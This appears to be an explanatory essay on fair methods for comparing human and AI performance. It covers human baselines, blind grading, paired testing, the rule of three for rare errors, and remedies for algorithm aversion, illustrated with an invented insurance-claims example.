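Small details of a test can decide whether people or machines score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions about pictures from ten standard tests and varied how long people could look at the pictures and whether they knew the question beforehand.

| Time to look at the picture | Question known beforehand | Correct answers |
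|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | No | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Yes | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | No | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Yes | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues gave the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen did better than people who had only a glimpse and did not know what to look for, but only six did better than people who knew the question and could take their time. On one of the ten tests, human accuracy varied by 24 points. A headline about superhuman vision could therefore be right or wrong depending on how the people were tested. Of 101 reports introducing tests of this kind, 52 gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for human participants.

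Testing people and machines under identical conditions is not always fair. One of the ten tests involves finding small details in large pictures. People scored 61 percent on it at best, although its creators had reported 99 percent on the full version. Participants could not zoom in, and some of the details were probably too small to see on their screens. Kang and colleagues recommend either allowing people to zoom or stating that the display limited their score. If the insurer's clerks can enlarge a scanned receipt at work, they should be able to do the same in the test.

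Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools as the AI. Tools also affect how well people do, as the doctors in Microsoft's study showed when they could look things up.

### Choosing the people

A machine can beat the average adult and lose to a trained worker, so "better than humans" means little unless we know which humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities in AI models. It cites a complaint by K. Wei and others that companies describe models as "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Under the standard, a company should describe how it recruited the human participants, how it got them to perform, how well they scored and how their test differed from the AI's. A company with no human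 baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison.

Burnell and colleagues propose rating an AI by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That suits a question about general ability, but the insurer should test its own clerks, working as they usually do with their usual software.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) relies partly on professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for success and speed. The analysis includes 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and leaves out failures, attempts at tasks outside the study, and attempts that broke the rules. This is a reasonable way to work out how long a task takes someone who can do it, but the 286 attempts can't be used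 to estimate how often professionals fail.

Counting only the best human attempt can also make people look more reliable than they are. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in planning and interpreting research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading, and uses the best attempt as its human standard. If each expert would succeed on 60 percent of tasks and their successes are independent, at least one of two experts will succeed on 84 percent. A machine that succeeds on 70 percent would then fall below the human standard despite being better than either expert. The best attempt is a sensible target for an AI that is supposed to match the best people, but a fair comparison would give the machine the same number of attempts.

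A weak human benchmark, by contrast, biases the comparison in the machine's favor. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) cites a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with answers physicians had posted on Reddit. Evaluators rated 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, but only 22 percent of the physicians'. Doctors probably take less care with strangers on a forum than with their own patients.

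Cowley and colleagues advise keeping members of the research team out of the human sample, because they already have ideas about how to do the task. They also advise screening out participants who aren't paying attention. This screening requires care, because real clerks are sometimes inattentive, and a company that leaves out their careless work will overrate them.

### Scoring, repeating and dating the test

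Graders should not know which answers came from the machine. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged how faithfully passages reproduced a literary style. Both groups were more likely to choose an AI's passage when it was falsely labeled as written by a person.

Labels do not always have this effect. *Know Your Author* (2026) reports no reliable difference between ratings of short stories labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. But hiding the source takes little effort, and it helps people judge both whether there was an error and how serious it was. The trial judges who thought injuries more serious when a self-driving vehicle had caused them knew the cause.

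Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI's results can vary wildly from one attempt to the next, especially on tasks with many steps. If an insurer compares a program with its clerks on 100 claims, running the program ten times on each claim shows how consistent it is, but the test still covers only 100 situations. The insurer also needs to test several clerks, since one may be unusually good or bad. Cowley and colleagues note that people tire and algorithms do not, so researchers may want to keep fatigue out of a test. But if the job lasts all day, the clerks' test should too.

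The insurer should test the version of the program it would use, with the same tools attached. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report the exact version and the number of runs, which would also make it easier to follow Bowman's advice on describing failures.

### When fewer errors cost more

Suppose the insurer follows all this advice and gives the same 1,000 claims to the program and to its clerks, with one clerk deciding each claim. Most errors are small, such as a payment that is slightly too low. A few are severe, such as leaving a family with nothing after a fire. Before anyone sees the results, the managers agree to count a severe error as 20 times as bad as a small one.

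| Invented results for 1,000 claims | Program | Clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors (cost 1 each) | 26 | 49 |
| Severe errors (cost 20 each) | 4 | 1 |
| All errors | 30 | 50 |
| Total cost | 106 | 69 |

The program makes fewer errors, but its weighted total is 54 percent higher because of the weight the managers chose for severe errors. If a severe error counts as w ordinary errors, the program's total is 4w + 26 and the clerks' is w + 49. The totals are equal when w is about 7.7. Managers who think a severe error is only five times as bad as an ordinary one should prefer the program, whose total would be 46 against the clerks' 54. Reasonable people could choose either weight, so the managers have to choose before they see the results, when they can't yet pick the weight that favours the side they already like.

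### Testing on the same tasks

Because the program and the clerks decided the same claims, the insurer can compare their decisions claim by claim, a method called paired testing. Only the claims that one side got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If both got the same 20 claims wrong, for example, those claims don't affect the comparison.

| | Clerks right | Clerks wrong |
|---|---|---|
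| **Program right** | 940 | 30 |
| **Program wrong** | 10 | 20 |

The program was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. If the two sides were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 40 tosses give a result at least as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 tries, so the insurer can be fairly sure that the program makes fewer errors. If the error totals had still been 30 and 50 but the two had never failed on the same claim, they would have disagreed on 80 claims, split 50 to 30. Chance produces a split at least that uneven about once in 30 tries, so the evidence would have been weaker.

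The difference in severe errors is much less certain. The program made four and the clerks made one. If all five were on different claims, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven three times in eight. Because severe errors account for 80 of the program's 106 points, the clerks' lower point total may also be luck. If the insurer tested 4,000 claims and the pattern held, the program would make 16 severe errors and the clerks 4, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 85 tries. Until it has tested that many, the insurer could let the program decide small claims and keep clerks on those where an error could ruin someone.

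The Singapore mammogram study compared readers in the same way. The AI came out ahead of senior specialists by 174 to 145. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten, so this result alone is poor evidence that the AI was the better reader.

### When nothing has gone wrong

If a program makes no severe errors in 1,000 claims, its true rate of severe errors could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no severe errors in n independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 claims. This is called the rule of three.

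After 1,000 claims without a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the insurer decides 100,000 claims a year, that would mean 300 severe errors a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the insurer would have to test 30,000 claims and find no severe errors.

The rule applies to people too. A clerk whose last 100 decisions were all correct may still be wrong 3 percent of the time. Ben, who thought that competent people err in perhaps one task in a thousand, would have needed to see about 3,000 tasks done without an error to justify his belief.

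Someone would also have had to check all 3,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who study the side effects of medical treatments, recommends that when a trial finds no harm, researchers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

People who count AI failures in the news face the same problem as drug companies, which learn of some side effects only when doctors or patients report them after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from such reports, and to apply the rule of three to their trials instead. The rule can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, because it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

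### Remedies that raise acceptance

A fair comparison is of little use if people ignore it. In the admissions experiment, most people who had seen the model's forecasts next to their own still bet on their own. Researchers have since tried many remedies for algorithm aversion, but they usually measure whether people use the algorithm more, which is an improvement only when the algorithm is more accurate than people's own judgment.

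Suppose people working alone err in 20 percent of cases, and a remedy raises the share who rely on a program instead from 30 to 70 percent. The overall error rate falls from 17 to 13 percent if the program errs in 10 percent of cases, but rises from 23 to 27 percent if the program errs in 30 percent. A remedy improves judgement only if it makes people more willing to use accurate programs than inaccurate ones.

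The best-known remedy is to let people adjust the algorithm's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict students' results on a maths test, with the help of a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 percent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, with 816 people, letting them move forecasts by only 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them move forecasts by 10.

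A third study measured the effect on accuracy. After a practice round, participants chose a method for ten more forecasts.

| Method chosen | Average miss, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unadjusted | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

People who could change the forecasts as much as they liked often made them worse. Limiting changes to 10 percentiles prevented most of the damage, and the resulting forecasts were about as good as the model's own. Participants chose their own methods, so some of the differences may reflect who chose which method. But the researchers randomly assigned whether people were offered limited or free adjustment, and the group offered limited adjustment did better.

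The forecasts improved because the model was better than the participants. Letting people move a forecast by 2 percentiles doesn't show them how accurate it is, and might make a poor model more popular too. Dietvorst and colleagues thought people might refuse a much worse model, but did not test one. They found that the same permission raised the share of people willing to use another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent. People seem to like having some control over any imperfect adviser, human or machine.

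The effect has not always held up. *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, by a different team, partly confirmed it but also reported problems reproducing the earlier results. In *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, a conference poster, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) found that letting people customise a decision aid did not significantly affect their trust in it.

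Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on remedies of all kinds meant to make people more favourable to algorithms, and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who received a remedy was more favourable to the algorithm than about 59 percent of those who did not. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. They think the most promising ideas include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Both could increase the use of a bad algorithm as easily as a good one, since a popular algorithm can be wrong and redescribing the task doesn't make the algorithm more accurate.

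Explanations are also often suggested, but they can backfire. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* describes an experiment at Tapestry, a New York fashion company, with staff who decide how many items to send to each shop. They were less averse to recommendations from a model they could not interpret than to those from one they could.

### Remedies that improve judgement

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn made people more willing to use it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports a similar result from five studies with 1,167 participants: people used algorithms more when they were labelled as "learning". The label would be misleading on an algorithm that does not improve.

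Describing an AI as a "black box" instead of giving it a human name also helped people choose the right problems for it, though only in one of two runs.

The most direct remedy is to show people the measured error rates of both humans and machines. In the experiments Zehnle and colleagues pooled, people favoured humans much less when the researchers presented the AI as the better performer, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

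A fair comparison needs the human error rate as well as the machine's. People who had to use the maths-test model's forecasts unchanged or not at all knew that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, but nobody told them how far off their own forecasts would be. Most rejected the model. In the third study, people who relied on themselves missed by 24.5 percentiles. Like Ben, they may have known the machine's error rate but underestimated their own. The insurer's staff will need both columns of its results, with the severe errors listed separately.
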